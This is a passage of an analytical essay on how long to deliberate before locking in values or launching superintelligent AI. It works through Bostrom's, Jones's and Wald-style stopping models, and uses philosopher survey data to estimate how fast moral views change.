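If a civilisation already faces a risk of extinction, adding a fairly mild risk of accidentally locking in its present values shortens the wait by only about thirty years. But the same lock-in risk cuts the wait from 500,000 years to 270 for a civilisation that is completely safe from extinction.

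Lock-in doesn't always make the best stopping date earlier. If the values that become permanent are always as good as the designers' best current view, g equals 1 − e at every moment and the second term disappears. Lock-in would then be like committing early by accident. That possibility would lower the value of waiting, but it wouldn't give the designers a reason to stop sooner. With steady learning and a hazard of 0.1%, they should still plan to stop after 170 years.

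That case requires institutions and AI systems to keep up with what people have learned. *ProgressGym* (2024) argues that the usual ways of training AI fail to do this because they neglect how values change over time. It also argues that AI systems then in use could already entrench biased beliefs. It proposes using data from different periods of history to train AI to follow changing values and anticipate moral progress, and provides benchmarks for testing this.

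Methods of this kind could make lock-in less likely and make the values that get locked in less outdated. Suppose they reduced u, the yearly chance of accidental lock-in, to 0.01% but left g at 0.5. With no hazard, the best wait would rise from 240 years to about 460 with steady learning, and from 270 to about 950 with slowing learning. Even this small chance of accidental lock-in would make it best to stop deliberating long before the loss of galaxies gave any reason to.

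## Bostrom's model of delay for people alive today

With steady learning and a hazard of 0.1% a year, the designers' best wait was 170 years, by which time everyone alive today would be dead. That hardly matters on the impersonal view, but in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how long to delay a superintelligent AI if only existing people count. The paper is about whether the AI is safe, not whether its values are right, and Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for future work.

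### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. He assumes that without it, people have 40 years left on average, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

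If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, each person's remaining life expectancy with a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than the 40 years expected without superintelligence as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend and improve life. If it raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

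### How long to wait for a safer launch

In the timing model, people can launch whenever they like, and safety research gradually makes a launch less dangerous. The model has four inputs:

- m₀ is yearly mortality before the launch, which is 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is yearly mortality after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or 0.07%.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which research lowers that chance, so that after t years it is p₀ × exp(−rt).

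If the launch happens after t years, a person's expected remaining life is:

E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀ × exp(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the level of risk at which to launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

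If the risk is already at or below p, people should launch at once. Otherwise they should wait until it falls to p, which takes (1/r) × ln(p₀/p) years.

Suppose research lowers the risk by 10% a year, so that r is about 0.105. People should then launch when the risk falls to 18.6%. At that point, another year of research would add about 27.5 years to life expectancy by making the launch safer, and living through the year would add one more. But a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch would take away about 28.5 years, which cancels the gain. This is Binder's condition with ordinary deaths in place of extinction.

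The table gives some of Bostrom's results for the best wait.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | None | 58 years |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

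As in the launch example, both very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch. The model gives waits of more than twenty years only when the initial risk is extreme and research lowers it slowly. The paper misprints the wait for one such case, a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, as 14.3 years. The formula gives 31.4 years, as a reader found by recoding the model.

Constant mortality is a questionable assumption. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of the world's 8 billion people. His 2.5% is three times as high because it spreads deaths evenly over time, though most will come decades from now as today's young people grow old. The model therefore exaggerates the loss from a short wait. With mortality at 0.8%, the 9.4-year wait in the table would be close to 20 years, or somewhat less allowing for ageing in the meantime. For very long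 waits the model understates the loss, since it implies that 8% of today's population would still be alive after a century.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom also tries discounting later years of life, but only to reflect pure impatience. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years of life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice then falls from 97% to 44% under his formula.

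Discounting usually lengthens the wait in this model, because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add, but has much less effect on the value of the next few decades, which a failed launch would destroy. In the launch example, discounting shortens the wait because the time before the launch has no value of its own.

The effect of discounting can also reverse within Bostrom's model if life after the launch is much better. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 11.3 years if life is equally good before and after. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 6.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

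| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 76 years |
| 3%, life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 27 years |
| 3%, life twice as good, risk-aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 32 years |
| 3%, life ten times as good | None | 4.1 years | 3 months |

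Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once. In the row with risk-aversion, Bostrom models this by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before, which lengthens most waits slightly.

A better life after the launch shortens the wait only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching while the risk is above 34%, because waiting improves the chance of getting that life. A longer life makes even less difference. When one reader called the 1,400-year lifespan arbitrary, Bostrom replied that in his fuller models even a billion-year lifespan would not always favour launching at once.

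### Why longer life justifies more risk than wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the working-paper version of his 2024 article, Jones considers an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year while it runs but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Society should run the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption (the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% risk). Jones puts the current American figure at about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average yearly consumption is around $40,000. The figure rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them.

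The best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If utility grows with the logarithm of consumption, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the target is only 5, below the current value of 6, so society should not run the AI at all.

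Jones finds that people can accept much larger risks if the AI also reduces mortality, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption. Lower mortality also drives Bostrom's results, but in Jones's model danger builds up while the AI runs, whereas in Bostrom's people die while they wait for it. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses for safety research. A correction in August 2025 showed that the original code had missed some cases in which a pause was best.

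### A short pause once the AI exists

Bostrom's fuller model separates the time before a superintelligent AI is available from a deliberate pause between having it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up when the pause begins, because researchers can test the actual system and use it in their work. He then expects progress to slow as they run out of easier problems.

In one scenario, the AI is available now. The risk of launching it falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. If the risk starts at 50%, it drops to about 35% in under four months and 26% after 1.3 years, which is the best time to launch in the model. Waiting another year would lower the risk by only 1.3 percentage points, while deaths during that year would reduce an average person's chance of living to see a successful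 launch by nearly two percentage points. If the risk starts at 5%, the best pause is under four months, and if it starts at 80%, just over six years.

If safety progress is fastest only once the AI exists, people may also gain by building it sooner. Suppose the AI would normally be ten years away, and the risk of launching it is 50% today and falls by 5% a year until then. If people could build it at once, their best plan would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it, 8.7 years before it would otherwise have been ready. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Gan borrows the idea for the scenario where a late pause achieves more than an early one.

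Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could push development towards less careful groups or turn into a permanent ban, and enforcing it worldwide might require controls that lead to a totalitarian government.

### Deliberating about values while people die

One can apply the same formula to moral deliberation, though Bostrom does not. Let the error probability e replace the chance of a fatal launch, and suppose that a launch with mistaken values would be as bad for existing people as death. If e is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the designers should launch at once. They should wait only if e is above 69%.

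Faster learning would not change this much. Starting from 50%, no steady rate of learning justifies waiting more than about ten years, whereas the longest wait in the launch example was 230 years. If the designers learned nothing until they suddenly found a perfect answer, their limit would be 29 years instead of 693. About half of the people alive at the start would have died by then in the model, though at real mortality rates that would take over forty years. People who hold the person-affecting view might therefore accept a few decades of deliberation, but hardly centuries.

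They may also have less to learn. The simple minds that worried the designers will exist only if the launch goes ahead, so on the person-affecting view their suffering is no reason to wait. Only mistakes that hurt people already alive matter on this view. For example, several readers of Bostrom's paper fear that whoever controls the AI could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and object that he treats death as the worst possible outcome. If a mistaken launch were as bad for existing people as a successful one would be good, the best wait in the example would rise from zero to about 37 years.

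All of this assumes that the launch saves people from dying. In Bostrom's model, one event brings both the medicine and the danger, but sending spacecraft to other galaxies does not cure anyone. If the designers could use their AI for medicine without launching the spacecraft, the deaths would be a reason to hurry the medicine but not to cut short deliberation about the galaxies. That would be possible only if an AI able to cure ageing can be put to work without permanently settling who controls it or what it values.

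### If ageing is cured first

Suppose medicine has already lowered mortality to one in 1,400 a year before the designers launch, and a launch would remove only the existential hazard of 0.1% a year. With e starting at 50% and falling by 1% a year, the best wait for existing people is about 177 years. That is slightly longer than the 170 years on the impersonal view, because existing people also enjoy the time they spend waiting. Once people can expect to live for more than a thousand years, the two views largely agree about how long to deliberate, provided mistaken values would harm existing people as much as death would.

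Bostrom's own figures, which concern safety, change less. If the AI is available now and starts with a 50% risk, the same drop in mortality lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate, or to 14.9 years at 1.5%. If people merely became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch in fifty years, because most of them could expect to live that long.

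He doesn't estimate how likely such a cure is. The therapist Damon Sasi, who writes as DaystarEld, objects that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but gives no probability to the one development he admits could postpone the launch considerably. By a rough calculation, a 20% chance of reaching 1,400 years without superintelligence would raise people's life expectancy without a launch from 40 years to 312, and lower the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice from 97% to 78%.

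Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine or in *cryonics* (preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later) would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. He adds, without giving numbers, that longevity research has been slow and that few people have signed up for cryonics.

### Objections to counting only existing people

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of using his narrow focus to deflect criticism. Bostrom can answer attacks on the conclusion, which Häggström considers reckless, by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies, while policymakers may take the result as advice. Häggström also thinks the model ignores what existing people want. Many care about future generations, and he expects that most would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living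 to a thousand.

On the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, Jan Kulveit makes a similar point about people who want their children to be happy or the world to continue. Bostrom replies that the person-affecting view may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately, though he does not endorse it as the whole truth. He accepts that concern for children favours waiting, but notes that people who care about their ageing parents have a reason to hurry. He says the wish for humanity to survive belongs in the impersonal analysis, which he has put off.

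Another commenter, habryka, thinks the person-affecting view is too implausible to be worth the effort. He argues that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answers that governments act more as if they were trying to benefit their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. But habryka considers caring less about future people very different from not caring whether there are any. Bostrom's evidence about governments supports only the first attitude, while the person-affecting view as he models it requires the second.

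Another reader cites a footnote where Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Under the now-or-never model, the certain death of almost 97% of humanity would then be worth 1,400 years of life for the rest. The reader finds this horrible, and adds that a 97% chance of killing everybody is worse, because there might be nobody left to rebuild. Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that his later models take more into account. He also suggests that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a risky technology to develop.

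The formula sets a level of risk at which to launch, so people who plan to wait three years should find a year later that they have two years left, if research has gone as expected. It therefore avoids the endless postponement that the reader also fears, in which whoever is alive next year has just as much reason to wait. But Bostrom does see this danger if the decision always rests with people who are neither old nor ill, since each new group may prefer to wait a few decades more.

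Existing people also differ in how long they can wait. An 80-year-old or someone with a fatal illness may not live through a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. People with hard lives would lose less if the launch failed and gain more if it succeeded. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date. Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

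Even a little concern for people who come later makes the preferred wait much longer. The reader who found the misprint reran the timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance that the launch kills everyone would fall from about 19% to 6%.

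## Weighing two moral views as evidence arrives

The best waits calculated so far, from Bostrom's few years to the designers' 170, can be set in advance because the models fix beforehand how fast the chance of error will fall. Real inquiry is less predictable, so designers would do better with a stopping rule that depends on what they find. If they set aside a century to debate whether simple minds can suffer, they might make a decisive discovery in the second decade, or none. Holding to the fixed date would mean spending eighty needless years in danger in the first case, and committing knowing little more than when they started in the second.

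### Wald's sequential test

*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (Epstein and Ji, 2019) traces the mathematics of such rules to the statistician Abraham Wald's papers of 1945 and 1947. In Wald's sequential test, an inspector checking whether a batch of light bulbs is good or bad tests the bulbs one at a time, rather than testing a fixed number, such as a hundred, and then deciding. Each result changes the odds that the batch is good, and she stops as soon as the odds cross an upper or lower threshold. This gives the best trade-off between the risk of accepting a bad batch and the risk of rejecting a good one.

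The same method can weigh two moral views, although this example is not Wald's. Suppose exactly one of two views is right, and the designers give them even odds. Each decade of inquiry yields one independent signal, which favours the right view 60% of the time. Committing to the right view is worth 1, and committing to the wrong one or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The risk of catastrophe is 1% a decade, about the same as the 0.1% a year in the launch example, and committing removes it.

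The value of stopping at a net lead of n signals follows in four steps:

1. Each signal multiplies the odds in favour of the view it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A lead of n signals therefore gives odds of 1.5ⁿ to 1. For a lead of five, these are 7.6 to 1, or 88% confidence.
2. The right view gains 0.2 signals a decade on average. If the designers stop at a lead of five, the right view is five ahead 88.4% of the time and five behind 11.6% of the time, so it is 3.84 ahead on average. Getting there takes 3.84/0.2, or about 19 decades, if no catastrophe intervenes.
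3. Let w(j) be the chance of eventually committing to the right view when it is j signals ahead, and s the chance of surviving a decade. Then w(j) = s × [0.6 × w(j + 1) + 0.4 × w(j − 1)], with w(n) = 1 and w(−n) = 0.
4. Solving this for a level start gives w(0) = 1/(xⁿ + yⁿ), where x and y are the two solutions of z = s × (0.6z² + 0.4). At s = 0.99, x is 1.0464 and y is 0.6371, so a threshold of five is worth 1/(1.2545 + 0.1050), or 0.736.

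| Lead at which to commit | Confidence | Average wait | Value at 1% a decade | Value at 0.1% a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10 years | 0.594 | 0.599 |
| 3 | 77% | 80 years | 0.712 | 0.765 |
| 5 | 88% | 190 years | 0.736 | 0.867 |
| 7 | 94% | 310 years | 0.706 | 0.916 |
| 11 | 98.9% | 540 years | 0.605 | 0.937 |
| 15 | 99.8% | 750 years | 0.506 | 0.927 |

The best threshold for stopping is a lead of five signals at the higher hazard and eleven at the lower one. It does not depend on how long the inquiry has lasted. A count of five signals to none gives the same odds as thirty to twenty-five, and the designers face the same hazard from then on, so they have the same reason to stop.

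If a mistaken commitment still achieves half of what was possible, the best threshold drops to three when the hazard is 1% a decade. The designers would then commit after about 80 years, with 77% confidence.

### What the rule gains over a date

If the designers had to choose a date in advance and then follow the majority of the signals, their best choice at a hazard of 1% a decade would be 150 years, which is worth 0.68. The stopping rule is worth 0.74, even though its average wait is longer, because it stops early when the evidence is clear and continues only when the evidence is mixed. Under the rule, slightly more than half of inquiries would end within 150 years, some of them after only fifty, and about one in twelve would last more than 400. At the lower hazard, the best fixed date is about 770 years away and is worth 0.89. The rule is worth 0.94 and stops more than two centuries earlier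 on average.

Looking only one step ahead would be a mistake here too, as it was for the foundation's leader with her two 70% sources. When one view leads by one signal, the next signal can at most restore the tie, so it alone can't give them a reason to switch plans. If they kept deliberating each decade only when the next signal might change their choice, they would stop after the first signal, with a value of 0.594.

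### Weak signals and disputed starting points

When evidence is weaker, the designers should accept more doubt rather than require a larger lead, because removing the doubt would take too long. At a hazard of 1% a decade, the best threshold is a lead of four signals whether each signal is right 55% or 75% of the time. At 55%, reaching that lead takes about 150 years and gives 69% confidence. At 75%, it takes about 80 years and gives almost 99% confidence.

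Overrating the evidence is more dangerous. Designers who think their signals are right 60% of the time will be 88% confident in a view once it leads by five signals. If the signals are right only 55% of the time, that view has a 73% chance of being right. The effect would be similar if the signals were not independent, as may be the case with philosophers who adopt one another's opinions.

People may also start from different odds. A designer who starts out 69% confident in the first view is in the same position as someone who started at even odds and has seen that view gain a lead of two signals. She will be ready to commit once that lead grows by three or falls by seven. If a colleague starts equally confident in the second view, they will both be ready only when one view has gained seven signals on the other. Waiting for both takes about 310 years on average instead of 190 and, judged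 from even odds, lowers the value from 0.736 to 0.706.

Epstein and Ji study a decision-maker who cannot settle on one set of starting odds, so she considers a range of them and judges each plan by the odds that make it look worst. She should stop if stopping is best under every set of odds in her range. She may also do best to stop even when continuing would be best under every set, because the worst case can change as evidence arrives, and no single set of odds captures how she values further study. In some cases she should decide without gathering any evidence.

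### When the stakes are unknown

The designers in this example know how much depends on their choice. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) compares that situation with one in which people must also learn how much better one option is than the other. An agent chooses between two items, receiving noisy signals about how much she would like each and losing a fixed amount of utility for each moment she thinks. If she knows how much better one item is, but not which one, the best stopping threshold is constant, as in Wald's test. If she doesn't know how much better it is, the threshold should fall towards zero over time.

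This is because she interprets a long period of indecision differently in the two cases. If she is sure that one item is much better, evenly balanced signals must be noise, and she is back where she started. If the items might be about equally good, balanced signals suggest that they are, so she has little to gain from further thought. Her estimates also move less as evidence accumulates, which is a second reason to stop. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the threshold, measured in accumulated signals, eventually comes close to

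1/(2c × (1/σ² + t/α²)),

where c is the cost of thinking for one unit of time, σ is her initial uncertainty about each item's value, α is the noisiness of the signals and t is the time spent. After a long time, doubling t roughly halves the threshold.

To see the effect in the two-view example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the designers' plans differ as before, and a 50% chance that both plans are equally good and worth 1, in which case each signal is equally likely to favor either plan. If the evidence is evenly balanced after 400 years, the chance that the plans differ has fallen to 31%. If it is balanced after 1,100 years, the chance is just under 10%. Another decade of study would then add 0.094 if the plans differ and lose 0.01 if they don't, so the designers should choose a plan by coin toss and launch it, whereas in the original example balanced evidence was never a reason to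 stop.

A falling threshold also makes slow decisions less accurate on average than quick ones, because the agent settles for weaker evidence as time passes. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) reports a related pattern among chess players, whose best moves go with shorter thinking times when a position gives strong signals. People should therefore not assume that a moral conclusion is sound just because it took centuries to reach.

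### Whether moral views fit this picture

For Fudenberg and colleagues' agent, large differences in value produce clear signals. This is plausible for snacks, since someone who much prefers one will usually notice quickly, but it is much less plausible for moral views. The more simple minds the AI will run, the more it matters whether they can suffer, but their number does not make the philosophical arguments any clearer. Similarly, Sophie's two careers looked almost equally good given her beliefs, although she stood to lose a great deal by choosing law if the impartial view was right.

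A long moral stalemate may therefore show that the question is hard rather than unimportant. Fudenberg and colleagues discuss earlier work on this case, in which the agent knows the stakes but not how informative her signals are. The threshold still falls to zero because she comes to doubt that she will learn anything more. But they expect it to fall more slowly, since she has no reason to think the options are equally good.

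Suppose one of the designers' plans is certainly right and the other worthless, but there is a 50% chance that moral inquiry produces only noise. If the evidence is still level after 1,440 years, the designers should give up and launch, with a 50% chance of choosing the worthless plan. When the plans might have been equally good, the limit was 1,100 years. The time it takes to build a lead now matters too. Five signals to none gives the designers 72% confidence in the leading plan, while 25 to 20 gives only 65%, because a slow, uneven inquiry looks more like noise.

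Giving up is reasonable only if they expect future inquiry to resemble past inquiry. A new method might yield better signals, or the stalemate might have arisen because both views are wrong. The example rules out both possibilities by assumption.

The economists expect people to think longer about houses than about lunches, even when the options differ by the same amount, because people start out less certain about the value of a house. For the same reason, a choice about the whole future should start with a high threshold. But in their model, thinking reduces the agent's payoff by a fixed amount, whereas a hazard threatens a share of everything the future is worth. Discounting is similar to a hazard in this respect, and their intuition is that it would lead people to stop earlier when both options look good.

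The threshold can also rise if the penalty for waiting falls fast enough, as Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki explain in an earlier version of the work, *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015). For example, designers whose threshold is a lead of five signals may have a lead of four when they cut the hazard from 1% to 0.1% a decade. They should then raise the threshold to eleven and keep debating, because waiting has become safer.

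### Safety tests before a launch

Bostrom works out a policy of this kind for superintelligent AI by extending his model of a pause between building the AI and deploying it. The people in charge do not know how dangerous the AI is, so they give equal probability to seven levels of risk, from a 1% to a 99% chance that an immediate launch would be catastrophic. Safety research steadily lowers the risk, and they test the AI each time the risk has fallen by another 20% of its current level. The chance that the AI fails a test equals its risk at that moment.

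If the AI is available now and research starts at the fast rate Bostrom assumes, the first test takes place after about ten weeks. By then, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. The tests become rarer as research slows. On the same assumptions, the second comes after about seven months, the third after 20 months and the fourth after six years.

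Bostrom calculates the best policy by working backwards from a distant final date, comparing launching with waiting at every combination of time and belief. In this scenario, the average pause is 1.4 years if the initial risk is 1%, 4.9 years if it is 50% and 8.9 years if it is 99%. The people in charge never learn the true initial risk, but the test results lead them to wait longer on average when it is higher.

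The table compares this policy with the best single pause they could choose without tests. The scenarios differ in when the AI becomes available and in how quickly the risk falls during the five years of moderate progress that begin 1.3 years later.

| AI available | Yearly fall in risk during those five years | Pause without tests | Average pause with tests | Launch risk without tests | Launch risk with tests | Gain in expected utility |
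|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| Now | 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 3.0% |
| In 5 years | 10% | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| In 20 years | 10% | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.1% |

Tests do not always make the launch safer. In the second scenario, they slightly raise the risk but shorten the average pause by two years, so fewer people die waiting and people do better overall. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and crude. They can identify a terrible system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. He adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers change their plans in response to the results.

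A moral plan would be harder to test than Bostrom's AI, since a plan based on mistaken values might pass every test that people with the same values could devise. Research also makes Bostrom's AI safer whatever the tests show, but in the two-view example neither plan improves, and waiting helps only by showing which is right.

### When more evidence stops mattering

People can sometimes tell in advance the most evidence that could be worth collecting. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, consider an animal or robot that can move towards a reward of known value or towards another whose value it must estimate from noisy observations. Its estimate is the average of its observations, so each new one changes the estimate less. After j observations, the next one can raise the expected reward by at most σ/√(2πj(j + 1)), where σ is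 the noise in a single observation.

Once this maximum is smaller than the net loss from waiting for another observation, no later observation is worth waiting for. If σ is 100 units and the net loss is 1 unit, it is worth waiting for at most 40 observations. Halving the net loss doubles this limit to 80. The proof assumes that every observation is equally noisy and that waiting for one loses more than moving to the chosen reward does.

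The two-view example has no such limit, because each new signal multiplies the odds by 1.5 no matter how many came before it. Whether there is a last useful observation therefore depends partly on the moral question. Designers who ask *whether* simple minds matter are choosing between hypotheses, so a late signal can count as much as an early one. If they instead ask *how much* such minds matter, new evidence will hardly change their estimate once they have enough independent observations.

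### Options that expire

While the designers wait for evidence, they may lose some of their options. In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study decisions in which information improves at each stage while some opportunities permanently disappear. In one example, a shop can order stock on Monday or Thursday. It will have a better forecast of demand on Thursday, but a cheap supplier stops taking orders before then. A more expensive supplier stays available, and its price doesn't change. On Monday, the shop should decide only how much to order from the cheap supplier, and leave the other order until it has the forecast.

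They prove more generally that if the expected gain from better information is at least as large as the loss from delay, people can focus on the choices that are about to expire and leave the lasting ones open. They may still let an expiring opportunity go. If the loss from delay is larger than the expected gain, they may have to make some lasting choices early. In the shop example, this starts when the surcharge on late orders from the expensive supplier reaches about 0.54 per unit.

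The designers might lose the option of a treaty on who may settle which stars, because rivals may stop negotiating once one of them can launch. They could decide later what kinds of minds to create. In the two-view example, when the evidence is evenly balanced, another decade of inquiry adds 0.099 through better information and loses 0.005 through delay, so the designers should settle the treaty and leave the question of minds open. When one view leads by one signal, the next signal adds nothing by itself, so the condition, which is sufficient but not necessary to justify waiting, fails. Waiting is still right because following the best rule from there is worth 0.743, compared with 0.6 for committing at once.

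If one of the moral plans expires, the designers should lower their threshold for committing as the deadline approaches. Suppose one plan becomes impossible after fifty years because it needs star systems that nobody has claimed. The designers can then receive at most five useful signals. At a hazard of 1% a decade, they should commit at a lead of three after thirty years, two after forty and one after fifty. The deadline lowers the value of their position from 0.736 to 0.656.

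These designers already know both views they might adopt. If nobody has thought of the right view yet, they also need time to find it and put it into practice. Carnehl and Schneider show that greater confidence in an initial idea can lower an entrepreneur's overall chance of success, because she puts off looking for alternatives until she has little time left to use them. A tighter deadline can lead her to start looking sooner.

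## How fast reflection changes moral views

The designers' best wait is 170 years on the assumption that each year of study removes about 1% of the remaining chance of error. Nobody has measured that rate. Researchers have measured how often people change their minds, both over years of professional study and after a few days of organised discussion, but changing your mind is learning only if the new view is closer to the truth.

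### Eleven years of professional philosophy

If long study leads people to the same moral answers, the effect should show up among philosophers, some of whom spend their careers on these questions. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, surveyed their views in November 2009. The survey drew 3,226 responses, including 1,803 from philosophy faculty or people with doctorates, and the main analysis covered 931 philosophers at 99 departments. A second survey in 2020 went to 7,685 philosophers around the world, and 1,785 (23%) completed it.

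Some people in the 2009 target group answered both surveys, so their answers show how their views changed. The last column of the table is a calculation that is not in the surveys. It treats everyone who did not choose a view as mistaken and gives the yearly rate of change in their share.

| View | Chose it in 2009 | Chose it in 2020 | Yearly change in error if the view is right |
|---|---|---|---|
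| Consequentialism (the right act is the one with the best results) | 29.4% | 23.7% | Up 0.7% |
| Deontology (some acts are wrong even if they have the best results) | 22.8% | 20.8% | Up 0.2% |
| Virtue ethics (the right act is what a person of good character would do) | 16.0% | 18.7% | Down 0.3% |
| Moral realism (there are objective moral facts) | 54.9% | 56.4% | Down 0.3% |
| Moral anti-realism (there are none) | 30.6% | 27.6% | Up 0.4% |

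These philosophers' views were slowly improving if virtue ethics is right, but getting worse if consequentialism is right. Nobody can therefore tell whether k was positive without first answering the question the philosophers were studying.

The figures are also rough, because the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several views and the table counts only people who chose one. Part of the fall in consequentialism may therefore come from the form. Opposite moves also cancel out in the totals. If a tenth of the group had switched from deontology to consequentialism and another tenth had switched the other way, neither total would have changed.

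Philosophers remain far from agreement. In the full 2020 sample, 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31% consequentialism and 37% virtue ethics, with some choosing more than one. About 48% thought it permissible to eat meat, while 45% favoured vegetarianism or veganism. Among specialists in ethics, 49% thought eating meat permissible. On simple minds, which the designers worried about, 35% accepted that some flies are conscious and 38% rejected it. For future AI systems, 39% accepted consciousness and 27% rejected it.

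David Chalmers, who ran the 2009 survey with David Bourget, focuses on convergence to the truth on the big questions in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015). A survey can show whether philosophers come to agree, but not whether the view they agree on is true.

### A change of mind that may not have happened

Of the 30 questions put to the same philosophers in both 2009 and 2020, the trolley problem showed the largest shift in their views. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Among those who picked an answer, 92% favored turning the trolley in 2009 and 86% did in 2020. A decade of reflection seems to have made some of them more reluctant to sacrifice one person for five.

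The 2020 survey, however, also included a new question about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, which most philosophers think wrong. The order of the two questions made a large difference. Of the philosophers who saw the trolley case first, 89% would turn the trolley, compared with 78% of those who had already seen the footbridge case. (One published table has these labels the wrong way round, but the accompanying text and a second table agree on this order.)

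If half the returning philosophers saw the footbridge question first and reacted as the others did, that new question alone would have lowered their figure by about six points, enough to account for the whole shift. Few of the survey's questions showed an order effect this strong, but the one affected here was also the one on which the same people's views seemed to have changed most.

### Changed minds and removed errors

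A simple calculation shows how far the two rates can differ. Suppose that each year a fraction *a* of the people who are mistaken correct themselves, and a fraction *b* of those who are right become mistaken. If e is the share of people who are mistaken:

- The share who change their minds in a year is ae + b(1 − e).
- The yearly fall in error is ae − b(1 − e).

Take a society in which 30% of people are mistaken. Each year 2% of the mistaken people correct their view (*a*) and 1% of the others become mistaken (*b*). In total, 1.3% of the society changes its mind each year, but the mistaken share rises by 0.1 percentage points because *b* applies to the larger group, the 70% who were right. In a second society, which differs only in that *b* is 0.2%, fewer people change their minds each year (0.74%), yet the mistaken share falls by almost half a percentage point.

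Over time the error in each society approaches b/(a + b), which is 33% in the first and 9% in the second. So if people have any tendency to unlearn what is right, some error will remain however long they study and however good they are at correcting mistakes. A survey of changed minds measures only the sum of corrections and new mistakes, but how fast error falls depends on the difference between them.

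The error probability is the chance that a civilisation commits to a mistaken plan, which can differ from the share of people who are mistaken. If the civilisation follows the majority, a rise in support for the right view from 49% to 51% corrects its plan, but a rise from 60% to 90% has no effect on it.

### A weekend of organised discussion

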